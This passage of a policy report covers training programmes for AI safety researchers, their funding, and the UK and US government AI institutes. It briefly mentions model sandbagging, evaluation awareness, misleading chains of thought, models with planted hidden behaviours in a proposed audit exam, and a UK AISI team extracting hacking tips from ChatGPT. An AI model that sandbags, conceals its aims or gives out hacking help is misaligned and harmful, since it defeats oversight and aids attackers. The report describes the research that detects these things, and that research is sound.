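| ARENA, May 2026 | 5 weeks | 571 | 26 | 5 |
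| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | 2,203 | about 120 | 5 |

In the May course, participants' average rating of their own interpretability skills rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10, though some got through only about half of the material in the interpretability week. Their average rating of their evaluations skills rose from 3.7 to 7.3.

Participants guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the four weeks of taught material on their own. By that estimate, the course saved them 5.6 weeks each, or 146 weeks across all 26, which is about three years of one person's work. The course may be worth more to people who would never have finished the material on their own. One participant said its main benefit was the structure and motivation.

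At the end of the ARENA course, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before it started. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA or in the office that hosts it. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply, and one was going into a neighbouring field. ARENA does not report a cost per participant.

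Many people with jobs or families cannot spend five weeks in London. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for them.

### Fellowships and doctorates

MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor who already does safety research. Its summer 2026 program ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London and remotely. Other fellowships use a similar model, including SPAR, which is part-time and remote, and one that Anthropic runs.

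MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes the summer selection. Of the 2,203 applicants, a language model screened out 212 who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language model scores narrowed the remaining 1,991 to 804, who could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of these, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants.

MATS gave each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Housing, meals, travel, a research manager and the mentor's time must add considerably to that $27,000. The computing budget has since risen to $2,000 a week.

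The MATS fellowship lasts twelve weeks, which is short for a research project. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to *Applying to MATS*, which brings their total training to 9 to 15 months.

A doctorate takes three to six years, depending on the country. MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd recommends one to many people. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, he explains that fellows with research experience do much better on average. About 15% of MATS fellows already have a doctorate. At ARENA's May course, 12 of the 26 participants had one or were working towards one, in subjects that included epidemiology and particle physics. People with this background can use a bootcamp or fellowship to change fields after learning to do research elsewhere.

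### Why the success rates mislead

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* states that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The share was about 80% when there had been 446 fellows. It may have fallen only because many recent alumni are still looking for work.

Neither figure measures how many would have entered the field anyway. MATS selects people who already have talent, motivation and often a record of research, and many of those it narrowly rejects presumably enter the field by another route. The same problem arises in studies of elite colleges. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) used a matched-applicant method to account for selection, and the apparent benefit of a more selective college disappeared for men.

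Self-reporting adds another bias. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied, a little over a quarter of the 446 people it counted a few months later. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 survey respondents cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make the field more capable. A stronger CV or a reference helps employers choose between candidates, but it may only help one candidate get a job that another would have done equally well.

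MATS's own selection scores would allow a fairer test. Applicants just above the score needed to reach the mentors are probably about as able as those just below it, so MATS could follow both groups for three years and calculate

effect of a place = (J_above − J_below) / (P_above − P_below),

where J is the share of each group working in the field and P is the share that got a place. Suppose 20% of the upper group and none of the lower group got places, and 46% against 40% later worked in the field. The effect of a place would be 6/20, or 30 percentage points. But with 100 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce that six-point gap.

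A lottery would show more clearly how MATS affects employment. MATS could take the last 60 people due to get offers and the first 60 on the waiting list, and draw lots among them for the 60 places. The margin of error on the difference in employment would be about 18 percentage points after one cohort and 10 after three. MATS now plans three cohorts a year, so it could reach the smaller margin with one year's recruits, though it would have to wait for their careers to develop. Mentors might object to losing candidates they ranked slightly higher, but they would lose little if they can't reliably tell these candidates apart.

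### How many people a pool of mentors can train

In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. By summer 2026 it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or close to one fellow per mentor. MATS roughly doubled its intake by recruiting five times as many mentors, so even the largest programme has not found a way to train more people per mentor.

The supply of mentors can grow if some fellows become mentors themselves. Let M be the number of mentors this year, k the number of newcomers each one trains in a year, s the share of newcomers who become mentors the following year, and d the share of mentors who stop. Then

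mentors next year = M × (1 + k × s − d).

Suppose 100 mentors each train three newcomers a year, and 10% of the newcomers start mentoring the next year. If no mentor stops, there are 100 mentors in the first year, 130 in the second and 169 in the third. They train 300, 390 and 507 people, for a total of 1,197. The table varies these assumptions:

| Newcomers who become mentors | When they start | Mentors who stop each year | Trained in three years |
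|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | 900 |
| 10% | Next year | None | 1,197 |
| 20% | Next year | None | 1,548 |
| 10% | Two years later | None | 990 |
| 10% | Next year | 20% | 993 |

If new mentors need two years before they start mentoring, they add only 90 people to the three-year total. Losing a fifth of the mentors each year has almost the same effect. A two-year delay is realistic. Joseph Bloom, for example, was a MATS fellow in winter 2023–24, has since mentored on another programme, and now leads UK AISI's Model Transparency team. A funder who wants more researchers within three years would do better to persuade existing experts to mentor than to wait for new ones.

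The number of mentors is only one limit on training. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from April 2026, found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, although many also have acceptance rates below 3%. The review attributes the unfilled places partly to selection. Programmes with thousands of applications have little time to assess each one, and even the best assessment methods only moderately predict job performance. The review suggests that programmes share details of strong candidates they have to turn away.

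### Who is in short supply

The same review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the roughly 620 technical FTEs in the September 2025 count of the field. The total will include some people more than once, because fellows often do several programmes. Eight of the 26 people on ARENA's May course were already doing safety work or fellowships. Even so, there are far more junior candidates than jobs for them.

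*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations in June 2026, not counting frontier developers. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Employers fill many senior jobs through personal contacts without advertising them, so the true share of senior jobs may be higher.

Employers complain of a shortage yet reject many people because they have too few staff to supervise new hires. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a lack of senior people who could supervise others, which forces organisations to hire only those who need little supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* likewise found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently. In the podcast, Kidd says that some managers at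 frontier developers have 10 to 20 people reporting to them. Another junior hire can then take up more of a manager's time than the hire's work is worth.

Employers' answers are biased, since almost any employer would prefer someone else to train its staff. An organisation that pays to train a junior researcher may lose that researcher to a competitor. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what organisations want to hire now than of what the field will need in five years. But they are consistent with the consultancy trial by Schons and colleagues, where firms also wanted a senior researcher to set the direction.

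People who manage research are also scarce. Kidd says that organisations with 10 to 30 staff find it hardest to hire people who can both manage others and understand the research, whom MATS calls "amplifiers". Most technical jobs still go to "iterators", who run experiments within an existing research programme, but Kidd expects AI coding tools to shift demand towards managers within a year or two. Barnes's respondents said that chiefs of staff were hard to find, as were people who had policy experience, spoke Mandarin, or were European citizens with knowledge of AI.

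The hiring managers MATS interviewed expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They reported that juniors often accept poorly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would notice, and somebody then has to rewrite it. If AI takes over junior work, though, newcomers will have fewer chances to develop the judgement that makes seniors valuable.

### What one employer looks for

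UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* vacancy is on Bloom's Model Transparency team and has a June 2026 deadline. The team studies evaluation awareness and misleading chains of thought, and its past work includes the auditing games on sandbagging.

Scientists need hands-on research experience with language models and must be able to code experiments. They also have to choose productive questions, write clear proposals and find flaws in safety claims. Engineers need strong software skills and experience with language models at scale. Everyone needs a record of good work and must be able to supervise AI agents and check their work.

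The advertisement doesn't require a degree. Experience with interpretability is helpful but optional, as is training through MATS or a similar programme. Useful extras for engineers include experience with models of more than 100 billion weights and with interpretability on models too large for one machine's memory.

ARENA, a five-week course, teaches some of this, including how to use Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. It is too short to give people experience with very large systems or much practice in choosing research questions. The employers MATS interviewed wanted its fellows to work in large shared codebases for the same reason. Some also thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently.

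### Specialists in formal verification

Fellowships offer little training in writing machine-checked proofs. ARENA's curriculum doesn't cover them, and none of MATS's seven tracks is for formal verification. The closest are its theory track and a security track that includes "physical-layer verification", which concerns hardware.

These specialists mostly train in university computer science departments. A course like the one in Bollig's lecture notes can teach a student how a neural network verifier works, but learning to keep a proof as large as seL4's consistent takes years of practice, usually during a doctorate or on a long research project.

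Nobody knows how many of them have moved into AI, and the September 2025 count doesn't help because it omits leading verification teams.

MATS's selection method shows why a move can be hard. For its empirical track, which is about machine learning experiments, the score is

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

Mathematics makes up a fifth of the technical score, or 7% of the total. MATS also multiplies the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience is distant from the projects they apply to. A research score of 90 out of 100 would therefore add 45 points to a machine learning researcher's total, but only 27 to a proof specialist's. This is reasonable for mentors who need someone to start experiments immediately, but verification researchers need a separate route into training.

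Retraining these specialists would probably be much quicker than training new ones. ARENA's participants thought they would have needed 2.6 weeks to learn its introductory material on neural networks on their own, while learning to manage large proofs takes years.

### Auditors, inspectors and officials

Somebody who commissions an audit or enforces a law needs to know what a test can establish, but doesn't need to know how to train a transcoder. The basics of evaluation seem quick to learn, since ARENA's participants thought they could have covered the course's week on evaluation in 1.3 weeks on their own. Some wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance. An auditor needs to know this to decide whether a developer's reassuring result is meaningful.

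Auditors can also take professional exams. In 2025, ISACA, an association for IT auditors, introduced the Advanced in AI Audit certificate for people who already hold an auditing qualification. But a written exam can't show whether a candidate would find a behaviour that a model conceals. In a practical exam, examiners could give candidates several models with planted behaviours and several without, then count both missed behaviours and false alarms. They would need new models regularly, because candidates would soon share the answers.

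MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't know which agencies exist or how rules get made, and that people learn this mainly by working in government. Technical fellowships such as TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, are one way to get that experience.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for AI policy and governance and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. Not all of them can take government jobs, which tend to be in Washington or Brussels and may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

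Inspectors who verify an agreement between states would need to understand chips and data centres as well as models. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, studied AI hardware and supply chains at SPAR with Aaron Scher, who worked on the draft treaty on superintelligence. Cankaya then continued at MATS and now works on verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This is a plausible route into inspection work, but it depends on a few mentors.

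### Whether the programmes mainly supply AI companies

Critics object that these programmes train staff for the companies whose models need checking. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among the organisations that have hired its alumni, but doesn't say how many each has hired. The skills also transfer easily to building more capable models. ARENA acknowledges this and selects people partly by how likely they are to work on safety instead.

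Some alumni go on to build models. In 2024, MATS listed three who described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic, at least partly on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The count may understate how many alumni contribute to capabilities, because survey respondents classified their own jobs and some safety work also makes models more useful.

Supporters reply that safety staff inside a developer can do work that nobody outside can. MATS's interviewees said that putting a safety method into a commercial model means reducing harm without damaging the model's other abilities, and that people can't study this outside a frontier developer. Alumni have also built up independent bodies, such as Apollo Research, whose chief executive doubts it would exist without MATS, and Bloom's team at UK AISI. People also move from developers to such bodies.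 UK AISI's technical staff, for example, include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The reply is a strong defence of training safety researchers in general, but a weaker one of training people to do independent checking. An Anthropic employee can make Claude safer but can't audit it independently. The programmes also depend on the companies for teachers. Nina Panickssery, for example, was a MATS fellow in 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored on both MATS and SPAR. Such mentoring adds to the supply of researchers, but a company that needed its staff for a product launch could quickly reduce it. MATS could help settle the dispute by publishing how many alumni work for developers, independent auditors and governments, and how many of those at developers work on safety.

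## How the research is paid for

Researchers who want to check AI systems without joining an AI company need another source of money for salaries and chips. Philanthropic foundations pay for much of this work. Governments also give grants, investors back a few start-ups, and companies and public bodies share computing power.

### Philanthropic grants

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months, for anything from credits for querying commercial models to launching a new organisation. Applicants first sent 300 words and heard back within two weeks, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Those who wrote a full proposal got a decision about two months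 later.

Calls like this attract people the funder has never met. But *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated digest of donors, notes that Coefficient identifies most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications.

These grants can be very quick. A typical one now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the foundation approved $10 million for him to start an institute. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of UK AISI, leads Resolution. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how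 well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 with about 70 staff, or about $14 million per person. It says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Fast approval saves staff time, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a bad grant.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly funds academics through calls with fixed deadlines. In 2026, it offered grants of two sizes, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million, for one to three years. Proposals were due in May for a decision in the summer. *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) adds that applicants could request computing. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* told staff about a separate Schmidt Sciences pilot that offered $300,000 to $1 million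 for interpretability research on detecting and reducing deception by models.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

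UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants six weeks, until 10 September, to describe the problem and their solution in 500 words, the deliverables in another 500, and the budget in 200. It allowed one week for choosing a shortlist. Each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks improving the proposal with a UK AISI researcher, and a panel that excluded these researchers assessed the result. Decisions were due in November, about 16 weeks after the call opened.

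UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, 101 of which were shortlisted. Less than 8% of all applications were therefore funded, compared with 59% of those shortlisted. Most rejections came at the first stage, when reviewers had the least information and a week to read 800 statements.

If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000. Grantees could also get computing power from Amazon and regular advice from a UK AISI researcher. Companies could get venture capital in exchange for shares.

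The fund covers much more than checking models. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability as one priority among many, including cryptography and cognitive science. One project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, tests a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what training will produce. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language. Both projects could make future models easier to check, but neither will soon help an auditor check a finished model built by another company.

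The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and two members of the UK AISI team that ran the fund are among Resolution's founders, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, a connection between Resolution's founding and the change in funding plans.

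UK AISI also has smaller schemes. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and decisions take up to about ten weeks. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. ARIA's £59 million budget for Safeguarded AI was more than twice the Alignment Project's budget.

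### The American research programme

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the British launch. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended a research programme on interpretability, robustness and control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it tries to cause harm. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. The plan did not set a budget or start date.

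DARPA had programmes on parts of this agenda before the plan. AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do, and SABER tests how well military AI withstands attack. In August 2025, NSF and the chip company Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models, which come with their training data and code. Interpretability researchers can use such models to trace a behaviour back to the training text that produced it. But the award does not fund research on how to check models, so it is weak evidence that the government has acted on the recommendation.

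### Spending by companies and investors

Researchers at a frontier developer don't need to apply for grants. A manager assigns people and chips, and work can start the same day on a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Four large developers had 90 technical FTEs in the September 2025 count of the field. At the $350,000 per person that IFP assumed for government staff, they would cost about $32 million a year. The actual cost must be much higher, because developers pay more and the work uses expensive computing.

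Managers at an AI company can quickly stop research that the company funds itself. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

Venture capitalists fund interpretability research when they expect somebody to buy it. Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, sells tools for understanding and changing models. It announced $50 million from investors, including Anthropic, in April 2025, and another $150 million in February 2026. The second sum is about four times the size of the Alignment Project. It can pay for engineers and chips that few universities could afford, but the company has to earn the money back. Customers may pay to make a model more accurate or to learn something from a scientific model, but fewer will pay to learn that a competitor's model hides its intentions.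 A company that depends on selling its methods also has a reason to keep some of them secret.

### Borrowed computing and shared models

Some companies donate access instead of money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models. Credits for a commercial chatbot, by contrast, normally provide only black-box access. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants with computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin.

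Interpretability researchers at universities can download open weights, but the largest models don't fit on their machines. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes up 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least 11 H100 chips. At 2025 prices, these would cost about $341,000, more than the smallest grant in Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot. The chips would also sit idle whenever the researchers were writing code or reading results.

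The National Deep Inference Fabric, which NSF supports with $9 million at Northeastern University, lets many groups share a very large model. A researcher writes a short program that names the layers to read or change and sends it to the service. The service runs the program on a copy of the model that is already loaded, then returns only the requested activations and outputs. Students can therefore do white-box experiments on the model from a laptop. They can't study an unreleased frontier model this way because its developer hasn't supplied the weights.

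### How much money there is

The 2026 figures in this table are mostly forecasts:

| Money from | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors | $60 million | $350 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
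| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot | $6 million | $30 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Alignment Project, first round | – | £27 million (about $36 million) | UK AISI |
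| Investors in Goodfire | $50 million | $150 million | Goodfire |

The foundations' rows add up to $492 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026. A third of the 2026 total is guesswork. The Longview figure is twice an estimate for the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is extrapolated from $130 million in grants so far.

Some money appears twice because Schmidt Sciences contributes to the Alignment Project, and Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants. Adding up what recipients report would increase this double counting. For instance, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to one research group from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

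Many of the amounts also cover several years. Coefficient's recent commitments include over $70 million for two years at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million for three years at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these commitments total over $138 million, or about $58 million a year. Alignment Project grants can last up to two years. The totals also include funding for training programmes, security and other work besides checking models. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, not $351 million, because it counts all the public grants from two funds.

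Even so, funding is growing much faster than the number of researchers. At $350,000 each, $1.78 billion would pay about 5,100 people for a year, eight times the 620 in the September 2025 count. Much of the money will be spent on computing or after 2026, but the comparison is consistent with Coefficient's view that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Senior researchers are in the shortest supply, and grants can't quickly increase their number.

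Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, asks whether safety funding can keep pace with the growth of the industry. In 2024, Coefficient, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million in grants to the field. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and development, about 30 times as much.

Outside groups therefore can't afford to build their own frontier models to study, and depend on developers for access. Testing a model costs far less than creating one, so the ratio doesn't mean that safety research needs 30 times more money. The ratio also doesn't measure how much developers spend on safety. Some of the $5 billion presumably paid for safety work, but the companies don't publish comparable budgets.

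### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient provided 71% of the foundations' money in 2025 and is forecast to provide about 56% in 2026. Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together are forecast to provide 90% of the 2026 total. If Coefficient's staff think a line of research is hopeless, the people doing it have few other places to apply. For example, Coefficient is so far the only funder of Resolution.

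Coefficient Giving replies that it now works with more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* states that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation that year, more than double the previous amount. That is about a fifth of its giving across all causes, including global health, and the letter doesn't specify how much went to AI safety. Applicants still don't get a second opinion, because the same staff advise the new donors.

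More donors would also provide little protection if they all got rich from AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Stan objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations.

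Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if those valuations fell by 80% within two years. Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, notes that Anthropic has since gone public, which makes its shares easier to sell but doesn't stop them falling. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have a lot of money in AI. A donor with half their wealth in AI companies would lose 40% of their total wealth in an 80% fall.

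One commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might not matter, since funding would be worth much less in such a world. That is true if progress stops, but people would still use the existing models, and developers short of money might cut safety work first. Grantees with several years of funding in the bank would be much better off than those waiting for the next donation.

### Company money and the choice of questions

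OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's budget. A company might prefer research that makes its products more useful over research that would delay a release. But OpenAI says its money does not "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of projects the fund can support, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

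The dates support OpenAI, since UK AISI published its priorities in July 2025 and planned to finish choosing projects by November, before OpenAI announced its contribution in February. But Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, and UK AISI's guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) also says that any restrictions on publication depend on the project and its source of funding. These restrictions could matter more than the scoring, because a company that can delay an embarrassing result could protect itself without choosing the research question.

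None of this shows that a company has used its influence, and the grantees include economists and physicists, whom a product team probably wouldn't choose first. UK AISI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the restrictions in each agreement and identifying which projects would have won funding without the companies' scores.

Donated access steers research more openly. Thinking Machines Lab had just released two open-weight models when it offered researchers credits, and it suggested they study how to make such models safer to release. It welcomed other ideas, but researchers can spend the credits only on Tinker, the company's own service. With cash, they could choose a different company's model or hire an assistant.

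### Short grants

The Alignment Project recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects, and only 4 to 6 for those that UK AISI funded directly. It expected work to begin about two weeks after the funding agreement. Several people at its applicant webinar asked how they could hire anyone in that time. If recruiting a postdoctoral researcher takes four months, a six-month project has two months left for research.

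UK AISI said applicants could add recruitment time to their plans and start later if necessary. But it would not pay for a full four-year doctorate, and the agreement would end if the lead researcher moved to another university. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones. A large university can cover salaries while it waits, but a new non-profit may not have the cash. UK AISI allowed advance payments in exceptional cases, but these would help only if applicants could count on them.

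Short grants suit work such as evaluations, which a team can build and run in six months. A three-year plan for testing today's models would be out of date before it finished. Formal verification is poorly suited to short grants. The tools and proof for seL4 took 20 person-years, so a team of five would have needed four years, twice the longest period the Alignment Project recommended.

Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient offer grants of up to three years, which is better but still shorter than many doctorates. The chance of renewal matters as much as the length of the grant, because a researcher with a two-year grant can take on a four-year problem if a second grant is likely. The Alignment Project's applicants could not rely even on the second round the government had announced.

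## Government institutes and regulators: staff, pay and powers

A government that employs researchers can keep them on one problem for longer than most grants last, and can ask developers for access that few university groups would get. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a body that checks advanced models, but the three bodies differ greatly in staff and legal power. By November 2026 the American one, CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

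| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | about 250 (August 2025) | under a third of UK AISI's | more than 140 |
| Technical staff | more than 100 | no public figure | most of the 40 or so in its safety unit |
| Money | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | about $15 million in 2026, including a loan | €46.5 million to begin with |
| Pay | up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders | $195,200 in IFP's costing | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
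| Nationality | nearly any, for many technical jobs | normally US citizens | EU citizens |
| Powers over developers | none | none | can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines |
| Access to models | voluntary | voluntary | compulsory on request since August 2026 |
| Publication | publishes some work, keeps much private | stopped in June 2026 | gives no details of companies' replies |

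### UK AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the whole workforce at roughly 100, but that figure probably covers only technical staff, because Transformer reported about 250 employees in August 2025, some 90 of them technical.

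Much of the institute's work is attacking models to find weaknesses before other people do. One team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. It shares such results with the companies so they can fix their safeguards. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its Model Transparency team, whose past work includes the auditing games on sandbagging, studies problems that are harder to see from outside, such as evaluation awareness.

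No law entitles UK AISI to see a model, so it depends on developers' consent, which they have so far given readily. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it released its findings six days later. In a House of Lords debate, a minister confirmed that the institute had both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

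In the same debate, a peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access to both models for everyone who was not a US citizen. An order like that could end UK AISI's access to a model even if the developer wanted to maintain it.

UK AISI's access also has limits. The institute says on its website that it has privileged access to the companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies discuss only their safety methods. The lack of training information is a serious gap for anyone looking for a concealed aim in a model. UK AISI apparently can't search a model's training data for clues, as Anthropic's own auditing agent could.

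UK AISI publishes a lot of research, but shares much of the rest only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a working method for extracting weapons instructions is dangerous in itself. But it also makes the institute hard to scrutinise. In September 2026, the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting.

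The best evidence of the institute's influence is a letter its directors wrote to the Prime Minister in November 2026 (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (as quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham asked them to publish the letter and cited it before a parliamentary committee. He also called for an international agreement, asked AI companies to work with the institute on new standards, and offered its expertise to other countries (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). However, Burnham decided when the public would see the warning, and a less receptive prime minister could have kept it private.

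UK AISI has lost leaders too. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, which helps explain why ministers listened. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of September. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, now leads the research organisation Resolution.

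Money is less of a problem. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October, without specifying the period it would cover. Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's budget to £106 million a year.

### CAISSI

CAISI, the American centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI can also spend a $10 million loan from a government technology fund over two years, which brings its 2026 total to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, including the loan. The ratio is closer to nine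 without it.

According to the same article, UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If that refers to the 250 people UK AISI had in August 2025, CAISI had at most about 80. It may have had fewer, since its $15 million budget would pay for 43 people at the $350,000 each that IFP assumed. Its staff are well regarded. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI.

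The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). (Current funding is usually given as $10 million, and the same $17 million increase would bring that to $27 million.) This would roughly pay for the limited version of the centre that IFP priced. The same request would cut laboratory funding at NIST, the centre's parent agency, by 14%.

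A bill in the House of Representatives would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount. According to Transformer, House rules currently prevent such bills from authorising more than $20 million for the centre.

Besides its money problems, the centre lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started as director. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

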